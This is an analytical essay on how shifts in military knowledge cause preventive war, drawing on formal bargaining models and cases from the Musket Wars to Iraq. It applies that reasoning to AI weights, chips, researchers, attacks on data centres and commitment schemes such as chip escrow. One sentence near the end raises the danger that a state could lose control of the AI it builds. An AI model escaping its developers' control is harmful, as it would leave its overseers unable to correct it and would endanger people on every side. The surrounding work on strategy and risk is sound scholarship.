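A deal can fail when only one side expects the knowledge to leak. Suppose the rival has a spy in the holder's laboratory and puts the chance of a leak, λ, at 50 per cent, while the holder puts it at 10 per cent. The rival will then offer at most 1.8, but the holder will accept no less than 2.6. The rival can't explain its low offer without exposing the spy. Something similar may have weakened the Baruch Plan. Klaus Fuchs had already described the bomb to the Soviet Union, so the promised American know-how was probably worth less to Stalin than American officials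 realised.

Resale lowers the price further, because a holder gains little by refusing a customer who can get the knowledge from an earlier buyer. Two holders who compete for the same customer may charge little more than the cost of teaching.

An advantage that will end soon also gives its holder a reason to use it while it lasts.

### A model of spreading weapons

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models an advantage that could end at any time. Two states bargain over a prize much as in Fearon's model, but after each peaceful period, chance determines whether a new weapon reaches a state that lacks it. A state may be more likely to get the weapon once its rival has it, because it then knows that the weapon works and its spies have something to steal.

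Neither state can control this spread or make up for it with more soldiers or a gift of land. Bas and Coe argue that a shift large enough to cause war would be too large to offset in these ways. Their view is more pessimistic than Chadefaux's model, in which the two sides can bargain over every source of power.

Suppose A has the weapon and B does not. A would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ once both have the weapon, and B has a chance λ of getting it in each period. War costs the two states c_A and c_B in every later period. A fights if

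**p₁ − c_A + [δλ/(1−δ)] × (p₁ − p₂ − c_A − c_B) > 1.**

The 1 on the right is the whole prize, the most B can offer A in each period before B gets the weapon. If the shift in power, p₁ − p₂, is no larger than the combined cost of war, A never fights, even if B is certain to get the weapon next period.

The figures below use δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.9 and a cost of 0.1 for each side, again a tenth of the whole stream of prizes.

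| A's chance of winning once B has the weapon | A fights if B's chance of getting it each period is above |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | A never fights |
| 0.6 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 7% |

So a large shift isn't enough to cause war if it is unlikely to happen soon. Bas and Coe also found that lasting shifts are more dangerous than temporary ones. *Peaceful Uncertainty* makes a related criticism of earlier models, which assume that states know how power will shift. States have to estimate this from past and present capabilities, and the models predict too many wars because they leave out that uncertainty.

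### Waiting too long

A rival usually gets closer to a weapon as it works on it. Suppose B is working on a weapon that would cut A's chance of winning a war from 0.9 to 0.5, and B's chance of getting it is 2 per cent in the first period, then 4, 8 and 16 per cent in the next three. A puts off the losses of war for three periods and attacks in the fourth. There is a 13 per cent chance that B gets the weapon before then, in which case A has to accept the new balance of power.

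B can improve its odds by hiding its progress. If A could watch every step, it would attack just before B finished. If A knows only that B is equally likely to finish in any of the next 20 periods, the chance that B finishes in the next period starts at 5 per cent and goes above 11 per cent only after 12 periods. B therefore has a 60 per cent chance of finishing before A attacks. Secrecy makes war less likely in this example, because A never knows that it has reached its last opportunity.

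### Muskets in New Zealand

In the early 19th century, European trading and whaling ships began to visit New Zealand's northern coast often. Māori tribes there bought muskets and started raiding tribes further south that had none. Earlier fighting between tribes had been local and short, and many clashes killed few people. The Musket Wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter.

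Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes attacked because they expected to lose their advantage. Europeans would soon trade elsewhere, and nobody could predict where they would land or stop the nearest tribe from buying guns. But muskets also made attacking easier, because their owners could fight from a distance, and potatoes, another European import, fed raiding parties on long journeys. In the model, a permanent advantage would have led to tribute instead of war, but real raiders may have preferred plunder. Evidence that tribes hurried to attack the neighbours most likely to get guns next would strengthen the preventive explanation.

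The tribes were buying finished weapons, so the case shows how an uncontrolled supply can cause war, whether or not the buyers learn anything.

### The end of the American atomic monopoly

Soviet atomic espionage is a clearer case of spreading knowledge. The United States lost no plutonium, weapons or drawings when Fuchs passed information to the Soviets, so a full inventory at Los Alamos would have shown nothing missing.

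American intelligence agencies thought the first Soviet test would most likely come by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. It came in August 1949. Bas and Coe, drawing on histories by Michael Gordin and Jeffrey Richelson, say the agencies erred because they knew little about the Soviet programme and did not realise how far spies had got into the American one, and because some analysts wrongly believed the United States had cornered the market in bomb material.

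Soviet leaders could infer that the Americans were probably underestimating them. If the Americans had not discovered the Soviet spies, they would expect a Soviet bomb too late. If they had, they would be feeding the spies false information and would know that the Soviet programme was in more trouble than Soviet leaders realised. In both cases, Soviet leaders would expect the bomb sooner than the Americans did, so they had good reason to keep hiding their progress.

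In June 1946 President Truman wrote a note to himself that included the words "drop one on Stalin", and senior officials seriously considered a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. Historians usually say they held back because an attack would have been difficult. The United States had sent most of its army home, had few bombs and did not know exactly where to aim them. Others think Americans would have found an unprovoked attack immoral.

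Bas and Coe add that the American government thought it had time. After the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War, it needed only two years to build the forces it wanted, and it could have done so in 1946–48 if it had expected the bomb sooner. This is plausible but hard to confirm. Gordin considers lack of military preparation the main reason there was no attack, and Bas and Coe accept that they can't tell from their model whether the cost alone would have prevented one. The theft matters to either explanation because it sped up the Soviet bomb and kept the Americans from knowing how close it was.

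### War before anyone has the weapon

Bas and Coe found that war can also start when neither side has the weapon. Suppose two states are evenly matched, and in each period the faster state has a 30 per cent chance of getting the weapon and the slower state has a 2 per cent chance. A sole owner would win 90 per cent of wars, and two owners would be evenly matched again. With the same costs as before, going to war now is worth 4 to the slower state.

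If the slower state is unlikely to copy the weapon, its rival has no reason to attack after getting it. Waiting one period is then worth up to 4.1, so the slower state waits. But if the slower state could copy the weapon quickly, its rival would attack to prevent this. Waiting is then worth only 3.6, so the slower state fights immediately. A good chance of stealing the weapon later can therefore make war start sooner.

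This result holds only if both sides know which weapon is coming and what it will do. Most new weapons change the balance of power only a little, so states that can't tell what the next one will be have less reason to fight over it.

Bas and Coe's example is the Six-Day War of 1967. Neither Israel nor Egypt had a deliverable nuclear weapon, but Israel was much closer to one, which gave Egypt a reason to strike first. Some historians argue that Israel thought Egyptian troop movements were preparation for an attack on its reactor at Dimona and attacked to prevent it, though others dispute this. The case also fits the theory awkwardly, because Israel, the rising state, started the war, and its attack makes sense only if it expected Egypt, the declining state, to attack.

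Some states get their weapons from allies. France helped Israel's nuclear programme, and China helped Pakistan's. Bas and Coe argue that talks about a future transfer can provoke an attack before anything arrives, and that a state that expects its supplier to abandon it may fight while it is still strong. They advise suppliers to change their deliveries slowly, match changes by the other side's supplier and hide their plans as far as possible. But states that know suppliers hide their plans may start to fear transfers that nobody intends to make.

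### Hidden programmes

In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, neither state decides whether to seek the weapon. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) makes this a choice. A state can pay for a military programme now and become stronger later. If its rival can see the programme, the rival can credibly threaten to attack, so the state never starts and there is no war, however large the shift in power would be. If the state can hide the programme, it may try to finish the weapon before anyone notices. Its rival knows this and may attack without firm evidence.

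Peace can be sensitive to the quality of information. Suppose the weapon is worth 1 to a state and costs 0.1 to build, and the state loses 3 if its rival attacks. The rival loses 1 if the state gets the weapon and 0.2 if it attacks. If the rival has a 25 per cent chance of detecting a programme, the state is better off not trying to build the weapon, and there is no war.

If the chance of detection is 20 per cent and the rival attacks only on evidence, the state gains slightly by trying. But if the rival is sure the state will try, it attacks even without evidence, and if the state is sure of an attack, it doesn't try. In the only stable outcome, both sides randomise, with the state starting a programme about 24 per cent of the time and the rival attacking half the time when it detects nothing. War breaks out in about 52 per cent of cases, and in nearly three-quarters of these wars the state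 had no programme. Attacking without evidence is a poor deterrent because the rival attacks states without a programme almost as often as states with one.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use this reasoning to argue that the United States invaded Iraq mainly to stop Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons, which would have made him far harder to remove later. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders less confident that intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time, and more afraid that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists.

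Inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002 after an absence of nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous, and the United States demanded proof that Iraq had disarmed. It became clear only after the invasion that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

Suppose a government thinks an enemy bomb would do a hundred times as much damage as a preventive war. It should then attack if it believes the chance of such a bomb is more than 1 per cent. Debs and Monteiro compare American policy to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which treated unlikely disasters as certain. They also explain why the United States didn't attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme. North Korea could already do terrible damage with its conventional weapons, so a war would have been much more destructive and a bomb would have changed less.

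The political scientist David Lake thinks bias and self-delusion caused the war, because Washington ignored evidence and Saddam misjudged American resolve. Debs and Monteiro concede that their theory can't explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would shift power so much. The theory also relies on doubt about whether a programme exists. To the extent that American officials were already certain Iraq had one, better intelligence would have helped only if they had been willing to believe it.

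### When the observer gets some warning

The theory of hidden investment seems to conflict with Bas and Coe's finding that concealment can prevent war, but the two differ in what the rival can see. A rival that can see the decision to start a programme may prevent it by threatening to attack. If the programme will go ahead anyway, watching its progress only helps the rival time an attack.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) combines the two situations in a model where a state chooses whether to pursue nuclear weapons and its rival gets occasional information about its progress. Without a deal, the rival waits until the weapon seems close. Chance then largely determines whether the result is a surprise bomb, a crisis or a mistaken war. Bas and Coe found that a programme's progress and foreign estimates of it explain how most real cases turned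 out.

They also found that better monitoring can encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. A government that trusts its intelligence can wait longer before acting, which gives the other state's programme more time to succeed.

A state's progress towards a bomb also affects what it can demand for stopping. In separate work on non-proliferation deals, Bas and Coe found that states are most likely to reach a deal when a programme has barely begun or seems nearly finished. A late deal has to offer the state more, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and keep working. A state can therefore gain from getting close to a bomb even if it never builds one.

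### Knowing how close the race is

Information about a rival can also affect how carefully states develop a technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled two states racing to build a dangerous weapon. Each can work more safely, but doing so makes it fall behind. The winner uses the weapon, which either works or causes a disaster that harms both states equally, so "risk" here means the risk of an accident, not of war.

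When a small lead is enough to win for certain and each state knows the other's capability, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is

**gap in capability / η,**

up to a maximum of 1. Here η measures how much a state minds its rival winning, from almost 0 to 1. If η is 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives the leader a 50 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, while a gap of 0.1 gives it only 11 per cent. States that learn they are far apart can relax, but states that learn they are close cut corners.

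Whether openness helps depends on how much a small lead matters. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, secrecy becomes safer than public knowledge of capabilities once a state that performs 0.1 better than its rival has more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning. States that don't even know their own capability are never more reckless than states that know only their own.

One of their historical examples is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Overestimating the Soviet arsenal may have started the build-up, but it can't explain why the United States kept building after 1961.

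In a race like this, a leader that didn't detect a theft would keep working as carefully as before, because it would still think it was far ahead. If it then discovered how small its lead had become, it would have a strong reason to be less careful.

### Is secrecy the main danger?

Debs and Monteiro's work suggests that secrecy may matter more to the danger of knowledge than three other features: the giver keeps it, no one can recall or retake it, and it grows through research. This would follow if a visible programme never causes war, however large the shift in power. Secrecy isn't unique to knowledge, since a government can also hide tanks or missiles.

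The objection is strong for Iraq, where the United States fought over a programme that did not exist. It is weaker for shifts that a threat can't prevent. Debs and Monteiro's peaceful result assumes that a state can choose not to become stronger and that its rival can credibly threaten to stop it. A threat of attack can't remove knowledge that scientists already have, and it isn't credible if the rival would lose more by attacking than it would gain from the delay. Visible economic growth or civilian research can also shift power without any decision to arm.

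Secrecy also results partly from the other features. A spy can steal a design unnoticed because the owner still has it, and a state that has dismantled its laboratories can't prove that its engineers won't start again. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba, then took them home after American aircraft photographed them. If Cuban engineers had learned to build missiles, the Soviet Union could not have taken that knowledge back.

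Some historical evidence suggests that secrecy isn't the whole explanation. According to the introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, many of the nuclear programmes that other states targeted were officially peaceful and under international safeguards. Israel also began bombing Iran in 2025 on the day inspectors were due at the Isfahan enrichment plant. But inspectors see mainly what a government declares, so the attackers may still have feared what was hidden elsewhere. Bas and Coe find that progress and intelligence estimates explain most outcomes, but this doesn't settle the question, because progress is itself the growth of knowledge.

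A better test would compare programmes that would shift power equally but differ in how much outsiders can see. If secrecy is the main cause of attacks, they should become rare once inspections are thorough, even if engineers keep learning. If it matters more that knowledge lasts, governments should still attack well-inspected programmes, usually before the engineers learn the crucial skills. Researchers could also compare secret deliveries of weapons with secret deliveries of designs, since a supplier can take back only the weapons.

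Real cases of this kind are few, and the most successful thefts may never be recorded. Laboratory games like the one Abbink and colleagues ran in Nanjing could test the two explanations separately. Experimenters could show the declining player the other player's investment in some rounds and hide it in others. They could independently vary whether a fight removes the investment for good or only for a round. If hiding the investment led to many more fights under both rules, and the rule itself made little difference, the objection would be much stronger.

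## AI models, chips and research skill as objects of bargaining

A leading AI company has model files that a spy could copy, chips that only one owner can use at a time, and engineers who are free to resign. These assets differ so much that a government has to decide separately whether to share each one with a rival.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model works, and they are the nearest thing in AI to a finished design. Training methods are the knowledge of how to produce good weights. A customer who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not its weights or training methods. Developing and running models takes specialised chips, which companies install in large data centres, and people who know what to try next.

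| Asset | Does the giver keep it? | Can the giver recall it, or an army remove it? | Does it help the recipient's research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No, once the recipient has copied them, but they age quickly | Yes, if the recipient can modify the model or use it for research |
| Training methods | Yes | No | Yes, probably more than anything else here |
| Access through a company's servers | Yes, apart from the computing time | The company can cut it off at once, but the recipient keeps the answers | Yes, especially if the recipient trains its own model on the answers |
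| Chips | No | The seller can withhold the next delivery, and an army can seize or destroy them | Yes, as tools |
| Skilled people | No | Only if they agree to return or an army takes them, and their pupils keep what they learned | Yes |

### Weights and access

China's government made a similar distinction in October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as separating technology transfer from access. A Chinese company that serves foreign customers from its own computers can still cut them off, but it can't retrieve model weights it has sent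 abroad.

The strictest rule in China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports. AsiaOne adds that the draft exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases. A ban could no longer keep that technology within China.

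American politicians worry about Chinese AI models already in use in the United States, many of which are open-weight models that anyone can download. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor as users.

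The committee compares these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. The comparison fits only partly, because a downloaded model needs no spare parts and keeps working whatever its maker does. China therefore can't threaten to take it back, as a lender of machines could. But recipients build products around a model, and would face years of work rebuilding them if they stopped using it. The committee also says that much of this use is hard to track and that ordinary tests may miss security flaws.

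A copied model loses value quickly. If a model cost $900 million in computing to train, a state that keeps up with advances in training methods could match it two years later for $100 million, at the rate Cunningham and colleagues estimated. A state that hasn't kept up saves more money by stealing the model, but it falls further behind.

A recipient can also copy part of a model without ever receiving it. In a technique called distillation, it asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee wants tougher action against such extraction, so it has some reason to emphasise copying over original Chinese work, and outsiders would find it hard to separate the two. But distillation makes server access less useful as leverage.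 In the earlier example, a recipient of borrowed machines had 9 to lose by breaking its promise. If it can keep half the value of a service by training a copy, it has only 4.5 to lose.

### Training methods

Stolen methods may shift power for longer than stolen weights, because they help the thief produce the next model too. AI can now strengthen this effect by doing some of the research. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

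Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could speed up other developers. If the company is right, competitors could benefit just from learning which uses of AI in research work well.

METR's estimate doesn't show how long the acceleration will last. The think tank IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says that researchers know less about how much this will speed up progress in AI's capabilities. Doubling the pace of research also doesn't mean that φ has passed 1, where a lead starts to widen by itself.

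### Chips and people

Chips are much more like land. A chip in a Chinese data centre isn't available to an American one, and an attacker can destroy the chip. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

Model weights and chips are worth more together, much like Romer's designs and factories. Suppose a state's capability is its stock of chips multiplied by the quality of its best model, and its chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' total capability. The leader has 4 units of chips and a model of quality 2, and the laggard has 1 unit and a model of quality 1.

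| What the leader does | Capabilities | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Shares nothing | 8 against 1 | 0.89 |
| Shares its model | 8 against 2 | 0.80 |
| Hands over one unit of chips | 6 against 2 | 0.75 |
| Does both | 6 against 4 | 0.60 |

The leader can share its best model and still be far ahead, because sharing it brings the two sides level only if they have equal numbers of chips. Handing over a quarter of its chips hurts the leader more. Its chance then falls by 14 points, or by 20 if the laggard has already stolen the model. A government deciding whether to export chips should therefore consider how well its companies guard their model weights.

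Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that Washington isn't consistently trying to win a race.

Bargaining over chips is partly bargaining over territory, because a large share of the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims. An army that took the island might capture the factories, but it would still need the engineers who run them.

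AI researchers, like those engineers, can work for only one side at a time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that many of the top researchers in an American government project would be Chinese nationals. Excluding them would reduce the risk of leaks, but some would probably move to China. The United States would then lose their skills and a rival would gain them, as would have happened if the Soviet Union had recruited von Braun.

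### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, should expect preventive sabotage. This could begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They worry most about AI systems that do AI research largely by themselves, because these could turn a small lead into a monopoly.

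Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They argue that if the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, China and Russia have good reason to attack before the United States finishes it, unless the two countries don't realise what is at stake, the project stays secret, or they think they can win the race themselves.

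Their argument depends on a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. The same kind of leap causes war in Fearon's river example, but Fearon doubts that AI will produce one. According to Rendall and colleagues' summary of his essay in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, a nuclear power's position may never weaken enough to make a preventive war worthwhile.

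Burdette and colleagues (2025) studied three scenarios in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Rendall and colleagues give reasons why states might hold back. Leaders who have never encountered superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not stop a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it's hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But they think a state might still take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very rapidly.

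The two sides could agree on the theory and still disagree about the risk of war, which depends heavily on what leaders believe. Suppose China would lose 50 units if the United States used AI to dominate it. In a limited strike on American data centres, China would lose 2 units and run a 10 per cent risk of a nuclear war in which it would lose another 100, for an expected loss of 12. If the strike has an even chance of stopping the American programme, it is worthwhile only if China puts the chance of domination above 48 per cent.

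Patell and Guest list three things that a rival may doubt: that AI can give anyone such an advantage, that the United States is about to get it, and that it would use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival. If China thinks each is 50 per cent likely, the chance of domination is 12.5 per cent and China doesn't attack. If it thinks each is 80 per cent likely, the chance is 51 per cent and it attacks. The newsletter Import AI inferred from the work of Burdette and colleagues that people who explain to governments how powerful AI may become could be making an attack more likely.

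Burdette and colleagues also found that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. This agrees with Bas and Coe's model, in which the sole owner of a new weapon attacks before its rival can copy it. The monopolist is also usually stronger than the laggard, which may hope to catch up by stealing the leader's work. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage could make any lead in AI very brief. That would reassure the laggard but give a leader that wanted to keep its monopoly less time to act.

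### What an attack on data centres could achieve

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect deterrence and sabotage to slow AI progress but not to stop it permanently. In the earlier calculation, delaying the weapon by three periods was worth only 27 per cent as much as preventing it altogether.

A race can make the same delay much more valuable. Suppose a rival is three months from a decisive system and the attacker is five months from its own. An attack that delays the rival by three months lets the attacker finish first, so it may be worth as much as permanent prevention. This is true only if the first system is decisive. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States and still got a deterrent. The rival would probably also retaliate against the attacker's data centres, and then it might be a long time before either side finished.

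Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that protecting data centres could make matters worse. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for RAND, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, because a rival has less to gain from attacking something that can survive. Both arguments are plausible, and which matters more probably depends on whether the rival would tolerate losing the race.

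### Promises of restraint

A government that leads in AI might prevent an attack by convincing its rivals that it won't abuse its lead. Patell and Guest explain why this is hard. A government that intends to dominate others has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a preventive war, so it will accept any fixed loss to look peaceful. To reassure its rivals, a government must face a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word, and in their model this penalty must be at least as large as what it would gain by breaking it. A sincere government may also change its mind or lose office once domination becomes possible.

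One proposal is escrow, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a third country that it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked anyone, that country could seize or destroy the chips. This works because chips are rival goods, so the United States couldn't use them once they were seized. Model weights would be poor collateral, because the United States would keep its own copy.

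Suppose the United States places chips worth 10 to it in escrow and would lose them by breaking its promise. If it could gain 8 by breaking the promise, it has reason to keep it. But if AI makes the country so rich and powerful that the gain rises to 30, losing the chips no longer deters it. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the escrow over time, or using assets that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. The United States might also take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so before their keeper could destroy them.

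Another proposal is automatic degradation. If sensors detected an American first strike, a mechanism would lock or destroy important American assets, perhaps by cutting power to military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint could bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could be disastrous, and a rival might try to cause one. The United States could also train new AI systems outside the arrangement, because its engineers would still know how.

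Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such measures today. They have more hope for milder ones, such as public commitments and closer oversight by Congress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of preventive war.

### Where the older cases apply

The most useful lesson from nuclear history may be that a state with plenty of knowledge can still lack a material it needs, as Germany lacked heavy water. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium for this reason.

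The comparison between chips and plutonium weakens with time. A plutonium bomb of the kind Iraq might have built needed about 5 kilograms, no matter how much its designers learned. If training a dangerous AI model takes 100,000 chips today and the requirement falls by two-thirds a year, three years from now it will take about 3,700. Limits on chips therefore delay dangerous models, and governments would have to keep tightening the limits. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

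The record of strikes on nuclear programmes is a poor guide to whether the United States or China would attack the other, because Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The closest precedent is probably the American decision not to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, but the Soviet Union had no bomb then either.

The territorial model has a different limitation. In Fearon's model, states keep the peace because they can adjust the border in small steps, each with a predictable effect on power. Governments could trade chips in small quantities too, but not a training method whose value neither side knows. Private companies also own most of what the governments would be bargaining over, though a rival may not distinguish between a company's capabilities and the state's. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities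 of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

Rendall and colleagues add that a state that wins the AI race might lose control of the AI it has built, a danger that has no parallel in land or bombs. If both governments believed this, the leader would have less reason to rush, and the laggard would have less reason to think that only war could save it from defeat. But the laggard would also have a new reason to attack, because an uncontrolled AI could harm it no matter who had built it.

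Secrecy also complicates bargaining over AI. Katzke and Futerman think states could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, partly because large data centres are hard to hide. But rivals can't see what runs inside them. Patell and Guest say an inspector would have to confirm both that the known systems are safe and that no secret ones exist. Anthropic's redactions may keep useful methods from its competitors, but they also leave foreign governments to guess how fast American AI is improving. A government that guesses too high may think it has to attack soon.
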